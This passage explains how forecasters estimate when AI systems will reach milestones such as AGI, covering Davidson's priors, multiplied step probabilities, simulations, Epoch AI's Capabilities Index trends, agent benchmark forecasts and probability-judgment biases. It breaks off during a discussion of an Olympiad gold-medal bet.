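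The same rule applies to the ten teams with an unknown multiplier. After m years of failure, their chance of a first success in the next year is 1 / (3 + m). This is Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of one third and one virtual success. The chance is 33% in the first year and 7.7% after ten years of failure.

To choose f for AGI, Davidson looked at comparable kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he made a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance within 100 years, or an f of about 1 in 300. Data on famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170 per year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

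When v is 1, the chance of success within the next k trials has a simple form:

k / (1/f + m + k - 1).

With f at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. It is 8.9% if f is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if f is 1 in 1,000. With f at 1 in 300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability only from 4.2% to 4.8%, so the choice of f matters much more than the number of years of failure.

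A very early start date can lower the forecast a lot if every year counts equally. People have tried to automate work since ancient times, and counting each year since 5000 BC as a trial would reduce the chance of success by 2036 to 0.2%. Davidson objected that technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

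### What counts as an attempt?

Counting each calendar year as one trial is crude, because it treats a field of ten researchers the same as a field of ten thousand. Davidson considered counting each researcher-year as a trial but rejected it. Under that definition, if the number of researchers keeps growing exponentially, each year adds a fixed share of all the trials so far, so the estimated chance of success in the next year would stay high even after a thousand years of failure.

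He instead counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Each new researcher then adds less as the total grows, which allows for diminishing returns. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for U.S. research as a whole, which he took as the normal rate. At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as at 4.3%, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 normal years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The formula then gives about 8%, twice the calendar-year answer.

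The forecast rises even though failures and future attempts increased by the same factor. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, early failures are unsurprising, so they lower the estimated chance per trial only modestly, while the extra future trials raise the total chance of success almost in proportion to their number.

Davidson's other unit for a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He estimated that this computing power had grown tenfold about 18 times since 1956, starting from what one dollar could buy that year. He expected it to grow tenfold another three to six times by 2036, depending on how much companies would spend. With six, the next 16 years would contain over a third as many trials as the previous 64, compared with only a quarter as many if each calendar year counted as a trial.

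| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central estimate | High first-trial probability | High, and counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are the chances of AGI by 2036. The estimate based on computing power is 15% partly because Davidson gave half the weight to late start dates, which leave out most of the failures. Without those start dates, his estimate was about 10%.

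### Why team-years can mislead

A forecaster studying several laboratories can reasonably count each team-year as a trial only if it is a new attempt. In that case, ten teams working for six years provide 60 trials. If all ten teams duplicate one another's experiments, the six years provide only six trials, and the other 54 team-years add almost no information about the goal.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 5% and there is one virtual success. Counting sixty failures lowers the chance per trial to 1 in 80, while counting six lowers it to 1 in 26. A forecaster who counts the duplicates is therefore too pessimistic about any single new approach. But that forecaster also expects ten separate trials next year, and so gives the field an 11% chance of success that year. If the teams continue to repeat one another, those ten attempts amount to one trial, and the chance is only 3.8%. The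 forecast is too high in this case because overcounting future trials has a larger effect than overcounting past failures.

Counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial doesn't remove the problem, because doubling the total adds about 70 trials whether the new researchers try something different or repeat old work.

The same issue arises when AI systems do the research. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* describes a system in which three parallel searches share their measurements. The system drops near-duplicates and weights each shared measurement between 0 and 1, according to how reliable its source is and how closely the two searches' circumstances match. Forecasters could likewise weight each team-year by how much it differs from earlier work. They would usually have to guess the weights, because outsiders seldom know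 exactly what a laboratory has tried.

### How well the forecast has held up

Davidson combined the three kinds of trial, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He also adjusted the weights of the rules for their past performance, so rules that gave a higher probability of AGI by 2020 lost weight when it didn't arrive. For example, if two first-trial probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 start with equal weight, the 64 failures change the weights to 39% and 61%.

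These numbers are what someone might have believed in 2021 if they ignored everything AI systems could do. Davidson intended them as a starting point and said they were probably too high for the next few years, because systems at the time were far from AGI. If a forecaster also assumes that AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%. But updating only on that fact ignores the progress AI systems made in those years, which may be much more informative.

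*Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from the AI trends research organization Epoch AI, called the assumption of a constant chance per trial "somewhat dubious" and stressed how much the result depends on a subjective choice of comparable achievements. Davidson had acknowledged both points. His first-trial probability was 1 in 300, not the 4% that Epoch AI gives, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as a trial.

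The rule also works badly when the forecaster has a good idea of the latest likely date. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a goal will take no more than 20 trials. With one virtual success, the formula puts more than half the probability in the first three trials, even if the forecaster has no reason to expect success that early. Davidson recommended spreading the probability more evenly between the earliest and latest plausible dates in such cases.

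He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he didn't carry out the test, so his report offers no evidence that such forecasts come true as often as their probabilities imply. Its most useful lesson is that 64 years without success are only weak evidence against a goal that always looked likely to take centuries. A very low forecast therefore needs some other reason to think the goal is hard.

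### Multiplying the chances of necessary steps

A forecaster can also list everything that must happen to reach the goal and multiply the probabilities of each. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for an Open Philanthropy contest. Their target was harder to reach than Davidson's. It required companies to have already deployed, on a large scale, AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than human labor costs.

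| Step | Chance by 2043 if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI beyond 2043 | 70% |
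| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions don't | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, while the contest's judges had estimates of about 10% to 45%. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, and they considered two ways their method might be unfair.

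One concern is that the steps are related. Once AGI algorithms have been invented, people will invest far more in chips, so the chip step should be more likely to succeed then than it is today. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would all succeed only 0.4% of the time if they were independent, but 58% of the time if they always succeeded or failed together.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by estimating each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They expected chip factories and power plants to be built much faster in a world on its way to transformative AGI. They also expected stricter regulation and a greater risk of war, which lower the combined probability. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is mathematically correct even when the steps are closely related.

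These probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the last few steps, a forecaster has to imagine that several very unlikely things have already happened, and modest errors accumulate across the steps. If we halve the chance of failure at every step in the table, for example by raising 60% to 80% and 16% to 58%, the result rises from 0.4% to 12%. Few people could defend one set of numbers over the other with much confidence.

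Splitting a forecast into separate steps can also hide trade-offs between them. Better algorithms need less computing power, so a breakthrough in software can make up for slow progress in chips. Suppose software and hardware each have a 50% chance of beating expectations, and the goal requires only that their combined progress beat the combined expectation. Treating them as two necessary steps gives a 25% chance of success, but if good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, the correct answer is 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined software needs and hardware progress when they estimated the cost step. But their separate steps for robots and chip production also depend on how good the algorithms are, because a very capable system might manage with simpler robots or fewer chips.

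The other concern is that some route to the goal may avoid one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had described the steps generally enough to cover any algorithm and any timetable. They acknowledged only one specific assumption, that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on conventional semiconductor chips.

In their table, the result rises from 0.4% to 1.0% if AI doesn't have to learn faster than humans, and to 1.7% if it also doesn't need cheap robots. It reaches 10% only if the cost requirement is also dropped, and then the target is no longer the one the contest specified. Much of the gap between 0.4% and higher forecasts of AGI therefore comes from how AGI is defined.

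An alternative route could also change several steps at once. If AI systems automated research before they could do physical work, they might speed up the development of robots, chips and better algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly speed up hardware progress, because chips are already close to known physical limits on energy efficiency. Whether their forecast is much too low depends more on this judgment than on the arithmetic.

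### Steps that different teams complete

In an uncoordinated race, multiplying the chances of the steps can also make a forecast too high. Suppose a goal requires two discoveries, and each of ten teams has an independent 30% chance of making each one. The chance that at least one team makes a given discovery is 97%, so multiplying gives a 94% chance that both are made. But different teams may make them and keep them secret, and the chance that a single team makes both is only 61%. A forecaster should therefore multiply the chances of the steps within each team before combining the teams, unless the discoveries become public.

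Davidson also considered splitting AGI into many independent parts, all of them necessary, and found that this barely changed his forecast if he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred. Having many parts makes success less likely in the early years and more likely later. Davidson made no assumption about how many parts were already complete.

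The estimate is much lower if the forecaster knows that several parts are still missing. Using Laplace's first-trial probability of 50% for each part, Davidson found a 20% chance of success by 2036 if one part was still missing after 64 years, but only 0.8% if three were. This assumes that solving one part gives no information about how hard the others are. If researchers solved most parts quickly, or if one new method could solve several of them, the true chance is higher. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities therefore has to explain both why each part is still unsolved and why the remaining parts would not be solved together.

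### A simulation with shared difficulty

A computer simulation avoids most of these formulas and makes it easy to change the assumptions. The forecaster simulates thousands of possible races, records the date of the first success in each, and counts how often that date falls on or before a given date. In each race, the forecaster has to draw random numbers for the shared causes before drawing those for the individual teams.

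1. Draw whether the goal is within reach. If it is out of reach, record that nobody succeeds and start the next race.
2. Draw one difficulty multiplier, M, for the whole race. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, pick a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculate M = -ln U.
3. For each team, pick a new U and calculate its waiting time, -ln U / (λM), where λ is its average hazard rate.
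4. Record the shortest waiting time and the team it belongs to.
5. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the results. The time by which half the races have had a success is the median.

Suppose U in the second step is 0.8. M is then 0.22, so the goal is more than four times as hard as the average rate of 5% implies. A team that draws 0.95 in the third step succeeds after 4.6 years, and a team that draws 0.6 succeeds after 46 years.

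An easy mistake is to draw a new multiplier for every team. The teams' difficulties then average out, and the long delays disappear.

| How the simulation sets the difficulty for ten teams | Median wait | 95% point |
|---|---|---|
| The same known difficulty in every race | 1.4 years | 6.0 years |
| A separate draw for each team | 1.4 years | 7.0 years |
| One draw for each of two methods, with five teams using each | 1.7 years | 13.9 years |
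| One draw for all ten teams | 2.0 years | 38 years |

All these rows assume that the goal is achievable. They can also be used to test the program, since a correct program should reproduce them closely. With 100,000 simulated races, the random error in an estimated probability of 50% is about 0.2 percentage points, so any larger uncertainty comes from the assumptions.

A forecaster who starts from each team's chance of success has to adjust the hazard rate for uncertainty about the goal's difficulty. If each team has a 20% chance of success within five years, the rate is 4.5% a year when the difficulty is known. With the exponential multiplier, the average rate has to be 5% a year to give the same 20% chance, because very hard goals reduce a team's chance by more than equally likely easy ones raise it.

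The simulation can include other features in the same way. The program can draw the number of secret teams at the start of each race, let some teams begin later, or stop all of them at once to represent a general halt. If success takes several ideas, the program can add up each team's waiting times for them. An idea that one team publishes can become available to the others after a delay. Sandberg similarly noted that for complicated networks of ideas, the formulas soon become impossible to write out but random simulation is still easy.

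The forecaster can also use the simulation to update the estimate when no team has succeeded. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the goal is out of reach, and otherwise one exponential multiplier applies to all ten teams. The median wait at the start is 2.5 years. If no team succeeds in the first two years, the forecaster discards every simulated race in which a team did, which leaves 55% of the races. Discarding them is valid only if a success would have become known. In the remaining races, the chance that the goal is out of reach is 18%, and the median further wait is 6.3 years.

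## How do forecasters extrapolate the best result of all teams?

A forecaster can track the frontier, the best result any team has achieved so far, and extend its trend. If the best score on a test has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 60, it should reach 80 in two years. Unlike adding up hazard rates, this method doesn't require an estimate of how many teams are competing or how likely each one is to succeed.

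Extrapolating the best result works only if something measurable improves before any team reaches the goal. For example, forecasters can track partial progress on a test with hundreds of questions, but not on a conjecture that a team either proves or doesn't. Extrapolation also assumes that whatever improved the best result in the past will keep improving it at the same pace.

### The best of many attempts

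The best result can rise because teams improve or because more teams try, but adding teams makes little difference. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the best result lies, on average, if each team's result is an independent draw from a normal distribution.

| Number of teams | Independent results | Results with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
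| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A field of ten independent teams would have to grow to about 110 to raise its expected best result by one standard deviation, and to about 3,000 to raise it by two. Even if the field doubled every year, the annual gain would shrink from 0.33 standard deviations in the first year to 0.27 in the third.

Correlation between the teams' results makes extra teams less useful still. With a correlation of 0.75, three quarters of the variance comes from causes that raise or lower every result by the same amount. Only the remaining quarter separates the teams, and because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, the best team's advantage is half what it would be if their results were independent. For any correlation r, the forecaster multiplies the advantage for independent teams by √(1 - r).

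A frontier that rises steadily for years must therefore owe most of its rise to teams that are getting better.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Single tests are poorly suited to tracking long trends because AI models tend to reach nearly perfect scores on them within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. Its Capabilities Index therefore puts many tests on one scale (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*).

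Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. On a test with difficulty D and slope a, a model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(-a(C - D))).

The score is 50% when the model's capability equals the test's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This is possible because many models have taken several of the same tests. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

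Two tests with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

The formula uses no dates, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimate uses data from September 2026 and comes from a line through 13 models that each had the highest score when they came out.

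The same data show that the frontier rose because the teams improved. In mid-August 2025, the best models from the ten highest-scoring companies averaged 141.4 points, and the leader scored 150.0. A year later, the top ten averaged 156.4 and the leader scored 162.5. Eight companies were in the top ten both times, and their best models improved by 14 points on average, the same as the yearly trend.

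In August 2026, the ten companies' scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the leader was 1.6 standard deviations above their average. Ten more companies with similar results would have raised the expected best score by only about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. This calculation treats the ten companies as a random sample, although they are the ten best.

The forecaster turns the trend into a date by finding when the line reaches the score that corresponds to the goal. Epoch AI's line reaches 170 points at the start of January 2027. The upper edge of its 90% prediction interval reaches 170 in mid-August 2026, and the lower edge would reach it around April 2027 if it continued at the same slope. These intervals describe the score of the next record-setting model if it comes out on a given date. They don't include uncertainty about when a company will release it.

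The line can be tested against one later model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026. For that date, the line gives 165.3 points, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and Epoch AI's page on the model gives it 167. This single success is weak evidence because the interval covers more than seven months of progress at the current pace. Epoch AI has itself called extending the trend a "naive forecast".

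Faults in the tests also affect the index. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimize their models for particular tests, which would make the models look more capable than they are. A forecaster who cares about a practical goal, such as replacing a software engineer, still has to judge what score corresponds to that goal.

### How often the lead changed hands

GPT-4 had the highest index score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more models that took the lead through June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

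These figures count models, and a new leader often comes from the same company as the previous one. The September 2026 data also contain 17 leaders after GPT-4, 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The lead passed between companies only nine times, and OpenAI's models held it for about 86% of the period between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the last of the 17.

Some changes of leader are too small to be certain. In an earlier edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7. The order matters for a forecast of one company's success, but it hardly affects a forecast for the field because the best score is almost the same in both cases.

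The number of records is further evidence that the teams themselves were improving. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) cites mathematician Alfréd Rényi's proof that the nth of several independent draws from one distribution has a 1 in n chance of being a record. Adding these chances gives an average of 2.9 records in ten draws and 7.5 in a thousand. When Epoch AI analyzed the changes of leader, its index covered 168 models released since January 2023. If their scores had been independent draws from an unchanging distribution, they would have produced about six records, but GPT-4 and its successors alone account for 18.

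*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reports a similar pattern across scientific, algorithmic and technological frontiers. Records came more often than random search would produce, but became rarer as attempts accumulated. They also came in clusters, and the more attempts had passed since the last record, the more it usually took to set the next one. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a new record is due because a frontier has gone a long time without one.

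### Forecasts for AI agents

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of six methods for forecasting the frontier by applying them to old data and comparing their predictions with what happened next. They used 38 models and six tests from a public leaderboard, and sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on.

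Each method predicted a model's test score from either its release date or the computing power used to train it. Some did this directly, using an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. Others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a test score with the S-shaped curve. This measure was either the model's Chatbot Arena rating or a single number summarizing its results on several tests. The table shows the typical error for models at the frontier, in percentage points.

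| Route to the test score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the summary of other tests | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date worked best, perhaps because it reflects better methods as well as greater computing power. Pimpale and colleagues combined it with the Chatbot Arena rating, which was available for almost every leading model. They acknowledged that some test periods were only about two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be for a year or more ahead.

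They then forecast scores on three tests of AI agents that use tools such as a code editor. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix bugs in real programs, Cybench tests their cybersecurity skills, and RE-Bench tests their machine-learning research skills. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert.

| Test | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
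|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The first two dates are for the best agents and the third is for a simple one. The large gap between simple and best agents on SWE-bench Verified comes from the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, but 62% with the best public agent built on it. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the frontier means the best model under fixed conditions or the best result anyone has obtained.

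In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, one of the highest scores any company had reported by January 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score about six points higher for the best agents, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical in their tests on old data. They had expected their forecast to be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models released before reasoning models appeared.

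The forecast of 90% by March 2026 is harder to judge because the benchmark is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might score closer to 84% than 100%, whereas the forecasting curve had a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. The central dates forecast for Cybench and RE-Bench are still to come.

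### Does information about competitors help?

A forecaster who extends the frontier ignores almost everything they might know about the competition, such as how many companies are close to the leader. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tested whether such information improves the forecast, using about 1.74 million product records from the catalogs of DigiKey and Mouser, two distributors of electronic components.

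From these records they built yearly histories of 204 capabilities, such as the access time of memory chips. For each year, they found the value that only the best 1% of that year's products reached, so that a few outliers wouldn't set the frontier. The frontier was the best such value up to that year. They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26% between one year with enough data and the next such year.

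M'Hamdi and Jeong compared two statistical models that estimate the chance of an advance in a given year. One used four facts about the frontier, including its recent growth and the time since its last advance. The other added 20 facts about products and manufacturers, such as how many manufacturers shared the top tenth of products, how long the leader had been ahead and how quickly the runner-up was catching up. To predict each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years. Each model made 2,393 predictions, and an advance occurred in 262 of those cases.

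The extra information made the predictions worse in 15 of the 19 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a case with an advance than to a case without one. The extra information lowered this figure by an average of 4.2 percentage points, or 2.4 points without the two worst years. A more flexible statistical model also did worse with the extra information.

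They also made the model overconfident. In the 122 cases where the larger model gave a probability between 20% and 30%, the average forecast was 24%, but advances followed in only 11% of cases. In the 40 cases between 30% and 40%, the average forecast was 35%, and advances followed in 10% of cases.

The simpler model wasn't good at assigning probabilities either. Its average squared error was 0.098, compared with 0.105 for the larger model. Giving every case the overall rate of 10.9% would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than both, but nobody could have known that rate in advance.

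A shortage of data probably explains some of the loss. The earliest fits used as few as 55 examples, which is very few for 24 facts. In 2016, one of the two worst years, nearly a third of the added values were missing. The same facts might have helped if the records had been more complete.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's result shows that adding plausible facts about competitors can make a forecast both less accurate and more confident, so anyone who adds them to an AI forecast should first check on past data that they help. The result doesn't show that the number of AI laboratories is useless information, because the study contains no data on AI. A catalog lists finished products, so it omits failed attempts, research budgets and the number of people working on a problem, all of which might help to predict an AI advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong also forecast whether a large step would come in a particular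 year, whereas extending a trend estimates the level several years ahead.

### FrontierMath and the limits of a percentage

A percentage score can't rise in a straight line forever, and near 0% or 100% it is a poor measure of a model's capability. The best scores on the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, have been near both ends. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on this level, Tier 4, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

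The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original set had 50 problems, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, has 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an error made the official answer wrong, a correct solution would have counted as a failure. The highest achievable score on the original set may therefore have been well below 100%, and some of the rise may be due to the corrections.

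We can use the index to test what a forecaster could have predicted in July 2025. At 14 points a year, the frontier would gain about 16 points by September 2026. Under the index formula, a score of 5% would then rise to 16% on a test with WeirdML's slope and to 62% on a test with ARC-AGI's. Reaching 97.6% would take a slope of about 0.4, almost twice ARC-AGI's. The forecaster could not have measured the slope, because nearly all scores on a new and very hard test are close to zero.

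The starting score was also uncertain. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers, which a system with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 15% could easily get. Applying ARC-AGI's slope to those two rates gives forecasts of 24% and 84%. The trend in the index was good reason to expect a large improvement on Tier 4, but a forecast of the score itself needed a very wide interval.

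The same problem affects dates. If the index rises 14 points a year, a score that starts at 5% takes about a year to reach 50% with ARC-AGI's slope, but about six months with a slope of 0.4. A forecaster can try a range of slopes from older tests and report the earliest and latest dates they give. Once scores approach 100%, the next forecast needs a harder test. On the revised Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a score of 97.6% leaves about one problem unsolved.

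### When the slope changes

The index avoids the ceiling of any single test, but its growth rate can still change. Before reasoning models, the best score was rising by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives about 144 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the difference of about 19 points is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The break appeared within months. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the upper edge of the older trend's prediction interval was about 139. Together, o1 and the slightly earlier o1-mini raised the frontier by 12.7 points, about a third of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The electronic components also tended to advance in bursts. In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected for closer study, 49 of 63 periods of rapid advance lasted a single year.

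The date of the break is less certain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Scores on a single test can also jump without a comparable change in the index, as they did on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

A forecaster can assign probabilities to several trend lines instead of relying on one. Suppose the goal is 14 points above the frontier. Reaching it would take a year at the current pace, two years at half that pace, and six months at twice that pace. If the forecaster gives these cases probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the goal has a 20% chance of taking about twice as long as the current trend implies, even before allowing for the scatter of models around the line. Epoch AI's data contain only one clear break in the trend in more than three years, so the forecaster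 has to choose these probabilities largely by judgment.

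## How well do people and expert panels judge whether any team will succeed?

Many forecasts of AI capabilities come from the judgment of a person or panel rather than a formula or trend line. Forecasting whether any team will succeed requires estimating the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that people misjudge this chance. In recent AI forecasts, though, the larger error seems to have been in judging how quickly all the teams were improving.

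### Betting on a red marble

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe bets of this kind in which participants drew marbles from a bag and returned each one before drawing again.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
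|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

A significant majority preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw. Participants also preferred the single draw to the bet on at least one red in seven tries. Most people therefore chose the less likely event both times. The bets in each pair differ in probability by only two percentage points, so we can infer little from these choices about the size of the error beyond its direction.

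The bet on at least one red is as likely to win as at least one of seven independent teams is to succeed when each has a 10% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attributed people's dislike of this bet to anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. People start from the 10% chance of red on each draw and don't raise it enough. When they judge the bet on seven reds in a row, they start from the 90% chance of red on each draw and don't lower it enough.

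Students made a similar error in arithmetic. One group had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and its median answer was 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order, which made the first few products larger, and its median answer was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320.

A race involves both kinds of event. Each team usually has to complete several steps, which is like drawing seven reds in a row, but only one team has to succeed for the field to gain the capability. A forecaster prone to both errors would overestimate each team's chance of success and underestimate how much having many teams raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

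### The same odds with a button

Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, repeated the marble experiment online with different numbers. Participants imagined a jar of 20 marbles, one of them red. They could choose 20 draws with replacement, which gave a 64% chance of at least one red, or a single draw with a 60%, 65% or 70% chance of winning, depending on their group. Of 300 participants, 217 chose the single draw, including 74 of the 100 in the 60% group, for whom it was the worse bet.

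Another 100 people directly estimated the chance of getting at least one red in 20 draws. Their average answer was 42%, which would be about right for ten draws.

The bias disappeared or reversed when Yousif and Keil replaced the marbles with a button. Participants imagined pressing it 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize each time, which gives a 63% chance of at least one prize. Their estimates averaged about 63%, compared with 38% for the equivalent marble problem. When they could bet, 71 of 100 preferred the 100 presses to a single press with a 65% chance, and about half still did when the single press had a 75% chance. In a version where they divided 100% among winning no prize, one prize and several prizes, they assigned only 25% to winning no prize, although the correct figure is 37%.

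Yousif and Keil think people take "1 in 100" to mean that about one press in a hundred is guaranteed to succeed. Putting a marble back in the jar reminds people that each draw is independent, while pressing a button gives them no such reminder. Treating an expected number of one success as a guarantee is a similar mistake. Anchoring cannot explain why people overestimate the button's chances, though Yousif and Keil accept that there may be explanations other than their own. For example, people might feel more in control when they draw marbles.

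Whether forecasters estimate too high or too low may therefore depend on how they picture a race. Ten laboratories making separate long-shot attempts resemble the draws in the jar experiment, while an industry that keeps trying until something works is more like the button experiment. Neither experiment involved research teams, so this comparison is only a guess.

### When a low guess is right by accident

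Suppose a forecaster knows that each of ten teams has a 10% chance of success and guesses the chance that at least one will succeed. If the guess is 22 points too low, as the average estimate was for the jar of 20 marbles, it will be 43% instead of 65%. The 65% figure assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, so 43% could be a reasonable forecast if they face the same obstacles.

| How the ten teams' results are related | Correct field-level chance | Error of a 43% guess |
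|---|---|---|
| The teams are independent | 65% | 22 points too low |
| The goal has a 50% chance of being out of reach | 45% | 2 points too low |
| The goal has a 75% chance of being out of reach | 25% | 18 points too high |

In each row, every team has a 10% chance overall, so a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence but does the arithmetic correctly will always say 65%. When the goal has a 50% chance of being out of reach, the intuitive guess is much better because two errors happen to cancel out. There is no reason to expect this in general, because anchoring pulls the guess toward the stated 10% regardless of what the teams have in common.

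Correcting only one of the errors can make a forecast worse. Someone who replaces intuition with the formula for independent teams can overestimate the chance that at least one team succeeds if they don't also consider what could make all the teams fail.

### Forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which top school students from around the world attempt six problems for up to 42 points. Several people and panels forecast how likely it was that any team's AI system would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025.

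In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for disagreeing about how AI will develop, discussed whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that one would do so in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano had looked up past problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on his estimate.

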